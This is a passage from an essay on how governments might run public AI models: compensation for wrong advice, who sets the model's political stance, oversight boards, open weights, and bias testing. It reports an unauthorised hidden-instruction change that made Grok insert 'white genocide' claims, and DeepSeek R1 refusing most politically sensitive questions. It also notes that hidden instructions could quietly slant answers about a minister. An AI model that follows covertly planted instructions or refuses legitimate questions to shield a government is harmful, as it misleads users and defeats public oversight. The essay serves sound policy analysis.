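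For official advice, the user could get a receipt showing the question, answer, date and model version. If the answer was wrong and she relied on it honestly, the department would waive any penalty, extend missed deadlines and cover her losses up to a limit. The record would also show whether she had hidden important facts or steered the model toward the answer she wanted. The waiters would still get their tips, but the city would have to share the cost.

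Such a promise could cost more than the computing. If three answers in 10,000 caused an average loss of $100, compensation would come to 3 cents per answer, nearly five times the price of a short GPT-5 answer in August 2025. Departments might then offer no advice at all. Capping each claim, as the RBI has proposed for fraud, would make the cost more predictable. So would starting with narrow questions that have one correct answer, such as when a form is due.

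### Who decides what a state-run model says?

UPI's operators don't have to decide how it should discuss abortion, but people will ask a public AI model about abortion and the government. The model's developers can't avoid influencing its answers, because they choose the training text, reward some answers over others and write hidden instructions. Making the model refuse to discuss politics is also a choice, and an awkward one if a refusal protects the government from an embarrassing fact. Developers can check an answer about whether unemployment rose last year against official statistics, but they can't do the same for an answer about whether the government's farm policy is fair.

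A hidden instruction can affect every user at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began to publish them. Users noticed because the answers were so strange, but they would have been much less likely to notice a slightly more favourable account of a minister's record.

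The developers of Apertus have published a charter of eleven principles, drawing on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus. During training, another model scored possible answers to controversial questions against the charter, and Apertus learned to prefer the high-scoring ones. Outsiders can use the charter to argue about the principles, but it doesn't settle how to apply them. Two people who both believe in neutrality can disagree about whether an answer is neutral.

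Independent tests don't settle it either. Paul Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that language models gave different answers to political questions when forced to choose from a list than when allowed to answer freely. Small changes in wording also changed the answers. A score on a political quiz is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to a real user.

The democratic argument for direct government control is that voters can remove ministers but not engineers. A government already decides what to publish on its official websites, so the tax ministry should decide how a tax chatbot explains tax law. A country might also reasonably prefer its own elected government's choices to those of a foreign company.

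Voters can't easily judge whether a state chatbot is biased, because it gives each user a different answer in private, while everyone who watches a state broadcaster sees the same news. China shows how a government can shape a chatbot's answers. Its 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and when the American testing company Promptfoo sent DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 questions on subjects sensitive in China, the model refused to answer about 85 per cent of them. DeepSeek is a private company, so a government evidently doesn't need to own a model to control its answers, but owning it would make control easier. Democratic governments are tempted too. India's IT ministry reacted sharply to one Gemini answer about Modi, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

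**An independent board** could set the principles, publish the instructions and order tests, as public broadcasters' boards do for news. Fixed terms would make its members harder to pressure, because ministers couldn't easily replace them, as with the BCB's directors. But somebody still has to appoint them. The British government chooses the BBC's chair, and in 2023 Richard Sharp resigned as chair after an inquiry found that he had failed to disclose his role in helping Prime Minister Boris Johnson get a loan. Anyone can also check a central bank board's record against its inflation target, but there is no equivalent target for political neutrality. People who lose an argument before the AI board will ask why a dozen unelected members decide which views are reasonable.

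The board couldn't review millions of answers, so it would have to rely on samples and complaints, and could miss a bias that appears only in one language.

**Open weights with no official service** would avoid an official voice. The state would pay for a model, publish it and let newspapers, universities and companies run their own versions. Users could compare them, and anyone who disliked the model's politics could retrain it. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI company, released a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 meant to answer the questions that the original avoided.

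But few people can do that, and most would use whatever version a large company put in an app. The original developers' choices would also remain in many of the copies. Barcelona's public supercomputing centre tested its open model Salamandra on questions that invite stereotypes. The model usually did well when the text gave enough information to identify the right person, but very badly when the correct answer was that nobody could know. To its credit, the centre published these results, but a village clinic that downloads the model may not have the skill to correct it. Without an official service, a person harmed by a wrong answer would also have no department to hold responsible.

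A government could divide the work by type of question. Each ministry would control, and be accountable for, a narrow service that explains the ministry's rules and links every answer to the relevant rule. An independent board would oversee any general assistant, and the operator would publish the model's weights when that was safe. Ministers could ask for changes, but the operator would have to publish each request and every instruction it gave the model.

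The board could then invite testers from every party in parliament to write matched questions, such as asking for the best arguments for the government's farm policy and then for the opposition's. If the model wrote three persuasive paragraphs for one and a warning for the other, the testers could cite that difference in a complaint.
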